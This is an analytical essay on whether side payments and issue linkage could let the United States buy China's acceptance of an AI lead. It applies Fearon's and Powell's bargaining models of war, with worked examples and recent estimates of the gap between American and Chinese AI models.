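# Side payments and issue linkage as ways to bargain over AI supremacy

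## What an AI leader would be paying rivals to accept

Side payments and issue linkage are old diplomatic tools for settling disputes over something the parties cannot easily share. A side payment is money, goods or another benefit given to the side that concedes. Issue linkage means settling two or more disputes together, so that a side's gain in one dispute makes up for its loss in another.

With advanced AI, states are disputing the lead itself. A state could in theory get so far ahead that it gets its way against all others and keeps doing so. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage, and "AI supremacy" means such an advantage gained through AI. Other states have good reason to fear it. The state ahead in AI (the leader) could try to get another state (the rival) to accept its lead in return for compensation, such as a share of the wealth that AI produces, a guarantee of the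 rival's security, a political or territorial concession, or a favourable settlement of another dispute.

What the leader gets for its money is less obvious, because "accepting" a lead can mean several things. The rival might agree not to race, which means giving up or slowing its own attempt to build equally strong AI. It might agree not to attack, which rules out air strikes on data centres and quieter sabotage, such as cyber-attacks on the computers that train the leader's models. Or it might agree only not to obstruct, which means it keeps selling the leader the minerals and components that AI hardware needs, and neither imposes sanctions nor organises other states to do so.

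A rival can sell any one of these promises without selling the others. China could promise to leave American data centres alone and still race as hard as it can. A promise to leave the race is likely to cost the most, because the rival gives up its own chance at the lead, perhaps for good. A promise not to attack costs little if the rival never meant to attack, but a great deal if it believes an attack is its last chance of staying independent. Cooperation over minerals or trade is probably the easiest to buy, because the rival provides it month by month and can withdraw it when the payments stop.

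A rival that stops racing gives the leader a more secure lead and more time to make its AI safe. The time matters because, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, a race pushes states to build very powerful AI before they can adequately control it. A deal could also help the leader avoid war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a war with a near-equal would probably do the United States great harm even if it had a good chance of winning.

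### Deals that both sides prefer to a fight

The standard tool for thinking about such bargains comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) began by asking why two rational states sometimes fight. War is costly, so they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

He illustrates the puzzle with two people who can keep 100 dollars if they agree how to split it. Either can fight instead, which costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole 100. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each. Neither should accept less than 30, and any split that gives each more than 30 leaves both better off than a fight would. The bargaining range therefore runs from 30 to 70 dollars for each person, and its width of 40 dollars equals the total they would waste by fighting.

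In the general version, let the prize be worth 1, *p* be the chance that side A wins a fight, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of fighting to A and B. If neither side minds risk, fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Such a settlement exists as long as fighting costs each side something.

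The range of deals both sides would accept shifts with their chances of winning. If one side's chance rises from a half to 80 per cent and each side's costs stay at 20 dollars, fighting is worth 60 dollars to the stronger side and nothing to the weaker. The weaker side should then settle for almost any positive sum.

The width of the bargaining range, relative to the prize, depends on the stakes. If a fight would cost each side 20 dollars, the range is 40 per cent as wide as a 100-dollar prize but only 4 per cent as wide as a 1,000-dollar one. If AI supremacy is worth as much as its believers think, the range may therefore be narrow relative to the prize, and a poorly judged offer can fall outside it. A fight that might turn nuclear is an exception, because its costs would also be enormous.

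Fearon's result needs three assumptions, and each of them can fail:

- There is one true chance of victory, and the two sides do not disagree about it too badly. If both are certain of winning, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no division of 100 satisfies them.
- Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Each would take half the prize for certain over an even chance of all or nothing.
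- The prize can be cut at any point, so that some feasible split falls inside the range.

Fearon's arithmetic for war also applies to a race, where *p* is the chance of finishing first and the costs are the money spent and the risks taken. A rival with a fair chance of winning will want a payment that reflects that chance.

Fearon's last assumption, that the prize can be divided, matters most for AI supremacy. A prize is indivisible when it can go to one side or the other but cannot be split in proportions that both would accept, like a house inherited by two sisters who refuse to live together. If the 100 dollars were indivisible in this way, the side left with nothing would fight, because a fight is worth 30 dollars to it.

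Two sisters who both want a house they can't divide can settle the dispute through compensation. With a side payment, the sister who takes the house pays her sister half its value in cash. With issue linkage, the sister who gives up the house gets her way over who runs the family shop. Fearon thought that, in principle, such arrangements could make almost any prize divisible.

AI supremacy would be an extreme power shift, meaning a change over time in what each side could secure by force. After the shift, the rival would be waiting for payments from a leader it could no longer hurt. This could create a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. For example, a seller will not post a bicycle to a stranger who could keep it without paying, although both want the sale. The prospect of depending on such a leader is one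 reason a rival might consider a preventive attack, meaning force or sabotage used now to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later.

### Whether one state could win AI supremacy

One of the two arguments for treating AI supremacy as indivisible is that a lead may compound. AI systems can do part of the work of building better AI systems, so the state with the best ones may improve faster than its competitors. Patell and Guest allow that this could turn a small American lead into a much larger one. If so, rivals that start nearly level will not stay that way, and an agreement to keep their shares equal would need constant correction.

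The other part follows from the definition. Patell and Guest describe a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. Two opponents cannot both have that ability against each other. Half of a decisive advantage is simply no decisive advantage, in the way that half a throne is not a smaller throne. (The wealth and safety that come with the position are another matter, since a leader could share those.)

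People who expect such an advantage point to new weapons, devastating cyber-attacks, skilled foreign interference and, above all, the possibility that AI could undo nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, predicts "complete dominance" for whoever holds superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Katzke and Futerman grant the prediction for the sake of argument, since they aim to show that a race would be self-defeating even if it were true. But they also set out the demanding conditions it depends on. Military capability would have to jump very fast. If it rose gradually, other states could keep rough parity through their own projects, or see the danger early and interfere. AI that spreads through an economy over years, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, might not give the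 state that leads its development a decisive military advantage. The leader would also have to overcome its opponents' nuclear deterrent. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States might be able to win an all-out war with China but still be unwilling to lose one major city in it.

Patell and Guest doubt the supposed capabilities, which they call speculative. They note that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. They cite forthcoming work in which Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not give a decisive advantage.

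The nuclear objection looks stronger than the one about speed. Fast progress is at least imaginable, since gains could compound. To disarm a nuclear power, a leader would have to be nearly certain that hardly any warheads would get through, and it could not fully test that in advance. Still, a state well short of supremacy could be strong enough to frighten its neighbours.

A rival's fear may be enough to affect bargaining. Patell and Guest argue that the risk of preventive action can rise if adversaries *perceive* a severe threat, whether or not the technology could deliver one. Because perceptions matter, the rival's doubts also limit how much reassurance it needs. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use one to threaten its survival. If it gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the previous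 ones were true, it would put the chance of the worst outcome at one in eight. It may also expect any advantage to be temporary. A payment might therefore satisfy a rival that faces a modest and uncertain risk of subjection, even if it could never compensate a state for certain subjection.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States leads in AI today, and China is its main rival. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the capability of AI models, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model to date and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

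Other measures make the distance look smaller:

- Open-weight models are models that anyone can download, and the best of them are Chinese. In a later count by Epoch AI, the strongest open-weight models since January 2026 trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months.
- On cyber tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured six to ten months for open models.
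- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a difference in performance of around 3 per cent, and Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index. Such percentages are hard to turn into months, because the last few points on a test can take the longest to gain.

Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one independent ranking in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Its rank also overstated its ability to carry out cyberattacks, which have direct military use. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that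 involved writing attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

These estimates put the gap at roughly four to eight months. They cover only released models, not those that companies on either side have kept private, and most date from the summer or earlier. The gap may since have begun to widen. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. American companies have also got better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai has missed the planned November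 release of its next flagship, and that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Unlike side payments, these measures hold the rival back without its consent.

A lead of several months does not in itself amount to supremacy. If progress stays gradual, China can probably follow closely enough to prevent a decisive advantage, but if leads compound sharply, half a year might be enough to secure one. Either way, China is close enough to have a real chance in the race, so by Fearon's arithmetic it would require a large side payment to promise to leave.

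Companies build the models, not the American and Chinese governments. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) describes an American frontier that consists largely of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a Chinese field of dozens, including a food-delivery firm. Patell and Guest think it still makes sense to treat the state as the actor, because a government can buy what its companies make or form closer ties with them, and because foreign governments may assume those ties are close even where they are weak. But if Beijing sold a promise not to race, it would have to hold dozens of competing companies to it.

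## The argument that compensation makes any prize divisible

Fearon listed indivisibility as one of three reasons why rational states might fight even though war is wasteful. The other two were that states hide what they know about their strength and determination, and that they cannot always trust each other to keep a deal. He found indivisibility the least compelling of the three. He accepted the logic but struggled to find a real dispute that fitted it. His examples were abortion in domestic politics and which prince should take the Spanish throne, and he called neither wholly convincing.

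Fearon's doubts began with the observation that disputes between states usually involve many things at once. A quarrel over a province is also a quarrel over its taxes, its ports and the troops based there, and states can settle these separately. If the central question has only two answers, a side payment or issue linkage can compensate the side that yields. States can divide money as finely as they like, so the whole package becomes divisible even if one item is not. If they cannot agree on a payment, they could take turns with the prize or draw lots for it. He concluded that some settlement within the bargaining range nearly always exists.

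He cited historical cases. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. In the nineteenth century the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia bosses have apparently drawn lots to share out construction contracts among their families without internal wars.

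The sales of Louisiana and Alaska show that states can sell territory, but neither France nor Russia depended on the land it sold for its survival. Cuba is closer to the case of AI, because the United States and Spain were on the edge of war when the United States tried to buy it in 1898. Spain did not sell, and the two countries went to war that year.

Fearon accepted that states often cannot arrange such deals in practice. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, and he doubted that anyone had considered letting the two candidates alternate, perhaps with three years for one and one for the other. Alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable in domestic politics. Nationalism has also made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was for rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Fearon therefore placed the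 obstacle mainly in domestic politics rather than in the nature of the thing in dispute.

It matters which of these is right, because a government can sometimes win over its voters or wait for a better moment, but diplomacy cannot divide something that is indivisible by nature. Fearon's view has since become the textbook one. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a page for students, teaches that indivisibility explains war in theory but not in practice, because states can make side payments.

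### The price of a rival's consent

Suppose that AI supremacy is worth 100 to whichever state holds it, that each side has an even chance of winning a fight over it, and that fighting would cost each side 20. Fighting is then worth 30 to each, as in Fearon's example of the 100 dollars. Here the prize can't be split, so the leader takes all of it and pays the rival a sum *t*, which leaves the leader with 100 − *t*. The rival does better than by fighting if *t* is above 30, and the leader does better if *t* is below 70. Any payment between 30 and 70 therefore leaves both better off than fighting, and this range is as wide as it would be if they could divide the prize.

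The range moves down as the leader becomes more likely to win. If *p* is the leader's chance of winning, the leader will pay up to 100(1 − *p*) + 20. The rival will accept no less than 100(1 − *p*) − 20, and will yield for nothing if that figure is negative.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of fighting to the leader | Value of fighting to the rival | Least the rival would accept | Most the leader would pay |
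|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 70% | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 90% | 70 | −10 | 0 | 30 |

When the leader would win nine times out of ten, the rival does better to give up the prize for nothing than to fight. The leader would still pay up to 30 to avoid a fight, which would cost it 20 and carry a one-in-ten chance of losing the 100. But it has little reason to offer that much if it knows the rival would only hurt itself by carrying out a threat to fight.

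The payment a rival can get thus depends on what it could do if the leader refused to pay, not on how much it stands to lose. Threats can also help the payer. Fearon noted that military threats made in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon keener to negotiate the sale of Louisiana.

A rival that is unlikely to win can still do great harm. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time, but the fight would cost it 60 instead of 20. Fighting is now worth only 30 to the leader, so it would pay up to 70 to avoid a fight, the same as when the odds were even. But fighting would still leave the rival 10 worse off, so the rival has to persuade the leader that it might fight anyway.

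Nuclear weapons give a weaker state a way to do that. Thirty years later, Fearon wrote about advanced AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, so the outcome depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which has the better army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. America's far larger arsenal has given it no noticeable power to make North Korea stop building weapons.

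Fearon expects advanced AI to leave this largely unchanged. Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike, and a worried state could add decoys or hide weapons where missile defences do not reach. A nuclear-armed rival without advanced AI would therefore still be dangerous to invade and could resist coercion over its vital interests. He does think a state leading in AI could use it to seize marginal territory in some cases.

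If he is right, how much the leader must offer for the rival's consent depends heavily on what it wants the rival to accept. A leader that wanted China to disarm, or to put its government at the mercy of the United States, would have to treat the contest as roughly an even fight or worse, because China would care more about the outcome. If the leader wanted only to keep a commercial lead or prevail in a minor territorial dispute, the rival could hardly threaten nuclear war over it and might settle for little. The 90 per cent row of the table describes AI supremacy only if AI removes the rival's nuclear deterrent, which would leave the rival in its weakest bargaining position when it had the most to fear.

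### Drawing lots for an indivisible prize

Fearon's conclusion does not strictly require side payments, because two states that cannot divide a prize can still divide the chance of winning it. Fearon mentioned this only briefly. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), built a general argument on it and concluded that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war.

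Powell treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose two states, A and B, are fighting over a territory worth 1 that only one of them can have. A wins it with probability *p*, and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of its value. The war is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If they instead draw lots with the same odds, the draw is worth *p* to A and 1 − *p* to B. Both do better than they would by fighting, however small *d* is, because their odds are the same and nothing is destroyed.

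In the even fight over AI supremacy, each side expects 30 from fighting and would expect 50 from a coin toss. The same reasoning applies to a race. If the leader has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first, and duplicated spending and accidents waste a quarter of the prize, racing is worth 52.5 to the leader and 22.5 to the rival. A lottery at the same odds would be worth 70 and 30.

Powell's result holds for any contest, as long as both sides agree on the odds and both expect it to be costly. It also does not need Fearon's assumption that states don't prefer gambles to certain outcomes, because a state that enjoys the gamble of war can get the same gamble by drawing lots at the same odds, without the costs of fighting.

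Powell and Fearon treat the losses from war differently, which affects how a weak rival would fare. In Powell's formula, fighting damages only the prize, so the loser gets nothing but suffers no further harm. A rival with a 10 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys 40 per cent of a prize worth 100 can expect 6 from fighting, and would want at least that much to stand aside. In Fearon's version, the war also harms the loser directly, and the same rival would yield for nothing. Fearon's version is probably nearer the truth here, since a losing state in a modern war can expect to suffer a great deal.

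There is always some deal that both sides prefer to war, even for an indivisible prize, but there may be no way to make them keep to it. Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute. Two firms can save the cost of a trial by going to arbitration, provided that each has roughly the same chance of winning there as in court. But arbitration achieves little if the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway.

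The same thing could happen with a draw for AI supremacy. Suppose the United States and China toss a coin for the right to build the most advanced AI, and China loses. It gets nothing if it honours the result and 30 if it fights, so it fights. The Mafia's lotteries avoid this problem partly because a family that cheats on one contract can expect trouble at the next draw, whereas a draw for a permanent advantage happens only once.

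A side payment would help hold the loser to the result of the toss, because the loser no longer gains by fighting if the winner pays more than 30. But this brings back the commitment problem, since the winner could refuse to pay. Powell's analysis of shifting power starts from this problem and gives the exact condition under which such bargains fail.

Taking turns would work even less well than a draw. A king who agreed to step down after three years might do so because his subjects and neighbours could force him out. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage can by definition keep it, so the state that went first could refuse to hand it over.

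Most governments would prefer a certain share to a gamble. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes that the United States and China agree, before either knows who will win, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. Both should like such a deal, since they would value a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of everything. The paper also warns that the winner would no longer have a reason to share once it had won.

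*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches much the same view as Powell. It dismisses indivisibility in a footnote, arguing that states can compromise on other issues or draw lots, and treats commitment as the main danger. According to the essay, if the leading state could guarantee that it would share its wealth and leave other countries alone, they would find this far more attractive than risking a nuclear war.

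### What the rival must believe about the payment

The range of 30 to 70 assumes that the rival values the payment, that the leader has it to give, and that the rival will be able to enjoy it afterwards. These assumptions are easy to miss in an example about money.

In the example, one unit of payment is worth as much to the rival as it costs the leader. Real payments may be worth less. The leader in the even fight will give up at most 70, and the rival needs at least 30, so a deal is possible only if the rival values each unit at more than about 43 per cent of its cost to the leader. Some concessions would easily meet this condition. For example, a leader made rich by AI might give away medicines or technology that cost it little but help the rival a great deal. However, some people will not accept any payment for what they are asked to give up.

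In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, Monica Duffy Toft (2001), who studies ethnic conflict, used refusals of side payments to defend the idea of indivisibility. She argued that the theory of side payments only replaces the question of when people see something as indivisible with the question of why some of them accept payment for it and others do not. She named the Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens as peoples who had refused such offers.

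Her main evidence is a comparison of two regions that sought more independence from Russia after 1991. Tatarstan bargained over taxes and oil, and signed a treaty with Moscow in February 1994. Moscow let it sell half of its oil wealth. Chechnya insisted on statehood, and Russian troops invaded that December. Money does not explain why Moscow compromised with Tatarstan but fought Chechnya, since Chechnya was a net drain on Russia's resources and produced less than 1 per cent of its industrial output.

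Toft explains the war in Chechnya by what each side thought it needed to survive. Chechens were a clear majority in Chechnya and believed that only control of their homeland would guarantee their survival as a people. Moscow feared that if one region left, others would follow until Russia fell apart. Tatars, by contrast, made up just under half of Tatarstan's population, and most Tatars lived elsewhere in Russia, so independence was never a realistic aim.

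She also tested the theory on more than 200 ethnic groups in dispute with their governments. As she expected, groups that formed a majority in their own region were much more likely to rebel. Groups in resource-rich regions were, if anything, less likely to be involved in violence, which suggests that governments and minorities can often divide wealth. But the analysis explains only about 17 per cent of the variation in violence, and her measure of governments' fear of setting a precedent had no statistically significant effect. Her evidence for that fear comes mainly from what Russian leaders said at the time.

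The Chechen war fits Powell's theory about as well as Toft's. In 1944 Soviet leaders had deported most of the Chechens, and more than a quarter of the deportees died. People who remembered this had good reason to doubt any offer that left Moscow in control of them, however generous. We cannot tell from the refusal whether they would have rejected any compensation for their homeland or simply did not trust Moscow to keep a deal. Moscow's fear of precedent is also less of a problem for Fearon than it looks. It means that Russia stood to lose much more than one poor province if Chechnya became independent, but a larger loss does not make the prize indivisible.

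Fearon showed that compensation is possible in principle, but Toft found cases in which people refused it and chose to fight, which still counts against applying his argument with confidence. A government that saw second place in AI as a threat to its nation's survival might do the same. We would need evidence about China, not just Fearon's model, to know whether its government sees second place that way.

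A more practical difficulty is that a government may not own what it would need to offer. The United States bought Louisiana from Napoleon with money that its government could raise. The profits of American AI belong to private companies and their shareholders, so Washington could share them with China only by taxing or buying them first. It also could not offer Taiwan as payment, as a prince might once have offered a province, because it does not own Taiwan. Timing is another problem, since most of the wealth that could fund a generous payment will exist only after the leader has pulled ahead. Until then, the leader can pay its rival only from its present resources or with promises.

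A promised fixed sum could also come to look too small. Patell and Guest observe that if AI brings very fast growth, amounts that look enormous today could soon seem trivial. They are writing about penalties for breaking a commitment, but the same applies to compensation. A payment equal to a tenth of China's present economy might look generous now but small beside the wealth of an AI superpower. A rival would therefore have good reason to ask for a percentage of that wealth instead.

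The remaining assumption is that the winner cannot use the prize to take back the compensation. The sisters' house, the standard example of an indivisible prize, makes this assumption easy to miss. A sister who gives up the house can spend her half of its value as she likes, because owning the house does not enable the other sister to take the money back. AI supremacy might enable the leader to take back the compensation it gave. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the extreme case, in which a state uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival.

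Even a modest fear of this makes a payment worth less. Suppose the leader offers 50 in the even fight, and the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader will later take it all back. The offer is then worth only 25 to the rival, so it would rather fight and expect 30. The leader would have to offer more than 60 to change its mind. If the rival puts its chance of keeping the money below 43 per cent, even the leader's maximum offer of 70 is not enough.

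## Why promises of payment can fail when power shifts

A rival that fears the leader will later take its payment back can use Powell's analysis of shifting power to judge how far to trust the offer. Without needing to judge the leader's character, the rival works out what the leader could get by force once the leader is stronger, and assumes that the leader will never settle for less.

### The most a leader can credibly offer

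In Powell's model, two states divide a new benefit, or "pie", in each period, like the yearly income from a province. Either state can fight in any period to lock in an expected share of all future pies, but fighting destroys part of them. Nobody can force the states to keep an agreement about later periods. In a contest over AI supremacy, the pie must include everything a victor could take, which means the loser's independence as well as the profits from AI.

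Each pie is worth 1. States care more about the present than the future, so a pie next period is worth *δ* today, where the discount factor *δ* is less than 1. All the pies together are then worth *B* = 1/(1 − *δ*). *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) and *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) are what the leader and the rival, respectively, can expect from fighting at time *t*.

Suppose power is about to shift towards the leader. To stop the rival from fighting now, the leader must offer it at least *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*). The leader can hand over the whole of today's pie, worth 1. From the next period on there will be *B* to divide, but by then the leader could take *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t* + 1) by force, so the rival will not believe a promise that leaves the leader with less. The leader can credibly promise only the remainder. Its best credible offer, valued today, is

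1 + *δ*[*B* − *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t* + 1)]

and the rival fights if *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) is larger than this. Since 1 + *δB* equals *B*, Powell can rearrange the test into what he calls the inefficiency condition:

*δM*<sub>L</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*)]

The left side measures how much the leader's fighting position improves between one period and the next. The right side is the losses the two states would avoid by not fighting today. If the improvement is larger than those losses, bargaining fails, even though both states fully know each other's strength and neither is bluffing.

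With a discount factor of 0.9, all the pies together are worth 10. If the odds are even and war destroys 20 per cent of the value, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to the rival. Suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise to 95 per cent next period. It could then take 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6 by force, leaving 2.4 for the rival. The leader's best credible offer now is 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16, so the rival fights. If the leader's chance will rise only to 65 per cent, the best offer is 5.32 and the rival does not fight. The rival fights whenever the leader's chance will rise above about 83 per cent.

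The other cases below use the same formula. In the last two, war destroys half of everything, a rough stand-in for a war between nuclear powers.

| Leader's chance of winning, now → next period | Share of value that war destroys, now → next period | Value to the rival of fighting now | Leader's best credible offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 65% | 20% → 20% | 4.00 | 5.32 | Peace possible |
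| 50% → 95% | 20% → 20% | 4.00 | 3.16 | Rival fights |
| 70% → 95% | 20% → 20% | 2.40 | 3.16 | Peace possible |
| 50% → 95% | 50% → 50% | 2.50 | 5.73 | Peace possible |
| 50% → 99% | 50% → 1% | 2.50 | 1.18 | Rival fights |

The third row shows that a rival that is already fairly weak can become very weak without fighting. A rival is more dangerous if it has a good chance of winning now and expects to lose that chance soon. China, a few months behind the United States, is closer to that position than a country with no advanced AI of its own.

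The last two rows show why nuclear deterrence matters for side payments. As long as war would be ruinous both now and later, even a large shift in the odds leaves room for a deal, because the leader could gain little by attacking later. But if the rival expects AI to let the leader conquer it later with little damage and near certainty, the destruction war would cause today may not deter the rival from attacking now. If Fearon is right that AI will not remove nuclear deterrence, the leader's promises to pay later are much easier to believe.

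Powell shows that the same condition covers three situations that Fearon had treated separately. The first is a rise in power that happens by itself, for instance through faster economic growth. The second is an advantage to whoever strikes first. The third is a dispute over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. A deal to stop racing partly fits the third situation, because a rival that gives up its AI programme increases the leader's advantage. The deal can raise the leader's later chances from 65 per cent to 95 per cent, and the rival would then need compensation for becoming weaker under the deal.

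### Slow shifts in power

Powell emphasises large, rapid shifts, and his condition compares one period with the next. Gaining an advantage gradually helps a leader avoid trouble only if the shift takes long enough.

Suppose the leader's chance still rises from 50 to 95 per cent, but over two periods. The leader can now give up the whole pie twice before it becomes dominant, which raises its best offer to 3.84, still less than the 4 the rival needs to accept. If the shift takes three periods, the best offer is 4.46 and the rival can accept.

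When states are more patient, a gradual shift must last much longer to cause war. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the pies together are worth 100 and fighting now is worth 40 to the rival. If the leader's chance of winning rises by 2.25 percentage points in each of 20 periods, no single step comes close to meeting Powell's condition. But the rival can get at most about 37.8 from a peace that lasts through all 20 periods, so it does better to fight. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) established the general result that slow but lasting shifts can cause war as well as sudden ones.

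For AI, a period might be a month, since the leading models change about that often. Few governments care much less about next month than about this one, so the discount factor would be close to 1. A leader that became dominant over a year or two could then cause the same trouble as one that did so overnight.

### How growth changes the sum

The pies in Powell's model never grow, but many people expect AI to make the world much richer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the hope that such growth would ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. Adding growth to the worked example shows when it would help, though the numbers are only illustrative.

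Suppose that peace multiplies every pie after the first by *G*, while a war now would prevent this growth, so fighting is still worth 4 to the rival. A leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning later could take 76 per cent of the larger pies by force, leaving the rival 24 per cent. The leader's best credible offer is therefore the whole first pie plus 24 per cent of the later ones, which is worth 1 + 2.16*G*. This exceeds 4 when *G* is above about 1.4, so the rival will prefer the deal to war if peace makes later pies just over 40 per cent larger.

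The result holds only if the leader still finds conquest costly and uncertain. If AI gave it a 99 per cent chance of winning and only 1 per cent of the value were lost, it could take 98 per cent by force. The offer would be 1 + 0.179*G*, and *G* would have to be about 17. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 95 years to become that much larger.

Growth does not help if the winner of an early war would also get the larger pies. The rival's gain from fighting now is then 0.4 + 3.6*G*, which rises faster with *G* than the leader's offer. If the later pies are twice as large (*G* = 2), fighting is worth 7.6 to the rival, and the leader can credibly offer only 5.32.

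It is unclear which version is closer to the truth. A war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could set AI back by years. But it would probably delay the growth rather than prevent it, and the winner could rebuild. A rival that expected to sabotage the leader's project and carry on with its own would also expect to get the benefits of AI later. So the prospect of great wealth gives a rival a reason to wait only if fighting would put that wealth out of its reach.

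### Paying before the shift

In the example where bargaining fails, the leader is only 0.84 short, and it is about to become very rich. If it could borrow against its future wealth, it could pay the rival 1.84 in the first period instead of 1. Together with the 2.16 it can credibly promise for later, this would bring the rival's total to 4. The leader would still get 6, compared with 4 from fighting.

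In *Bargaining and War*, a survey of formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2013) explain that if both sides know everything relevant and there is no limit on what one can pay the other today, their inability to make binding promises does not lead to war. It can lead to war when payment has to come out of current output. A state may be unable to borrow the rest because its promises to bankers are no more binding than its promises to rivals, since nobody can force it to repay.

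Baliga and Sjöström treat this limit on payments as a form of indivisibility, while Powell treats indivisibility as a form of the commitment problem. Either way, the practical advice is to pay as much as possible before power shifts. The United States can borrow far more than its yearly income from AI, so it may face a looser limit than the state in the model.

An early payment must also be something the leader cannot take back later. The leader cannot do so in Powell's model, because the pie divided in each period is gone by the end of it. But if a rival was paid in gold or shares in American companies and still held them when the leader became dominant, the leader could seize them. Food, medicine or a paid-off debt would be safer, though it is hard to imagine a government giving up its AI programme for these.

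### When the rival breaks its side of the deal

Paying early is also risky, because the rival may take the money and race anyway. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the temptation to race. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, and one of them will get it first. They choose at the same time whether to proceed at a normal pace or at a faster, riskier one. When the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of hurrying, each country tends to hurry, although both may do better if they slow down together.

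A lump sum would not change that choice. The rival would have the money whether it raced or not, so racing would remain as attractive as before. The leader might prefer to pay in instalments and stop if it caught the rival cheating. Suppose it paid 0.3 per period and needed one period to discover a secret project. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rival that cheated would risk losing later payments with a present value of 2.7. The deal would be self-enforcing on the rival's side as long as the rival expected to gain less than that by cheating.

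A leader that has become dominant has little reason to keep paying instalments. The rival wants its money early, before the leader can refuse to pay, while the leader wants to pay late, after it has seen the rival keep its word, so a schedule that reassures one worries the other. Frequent small payments would reduce the amount at risk on either side, but only while the rival can still respond to a missed one. After that, the leader's promise would need other backing, such as assets held by a third party.

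The leader's difficulty also depends on how quickly it could detect a secret project. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Their view seems less convincing now that the most capable systems come from companies that also sell them to the public. A deal that banned only the very largest training runs might still be enforceable, since those need a great many chips in one place or closely linked.

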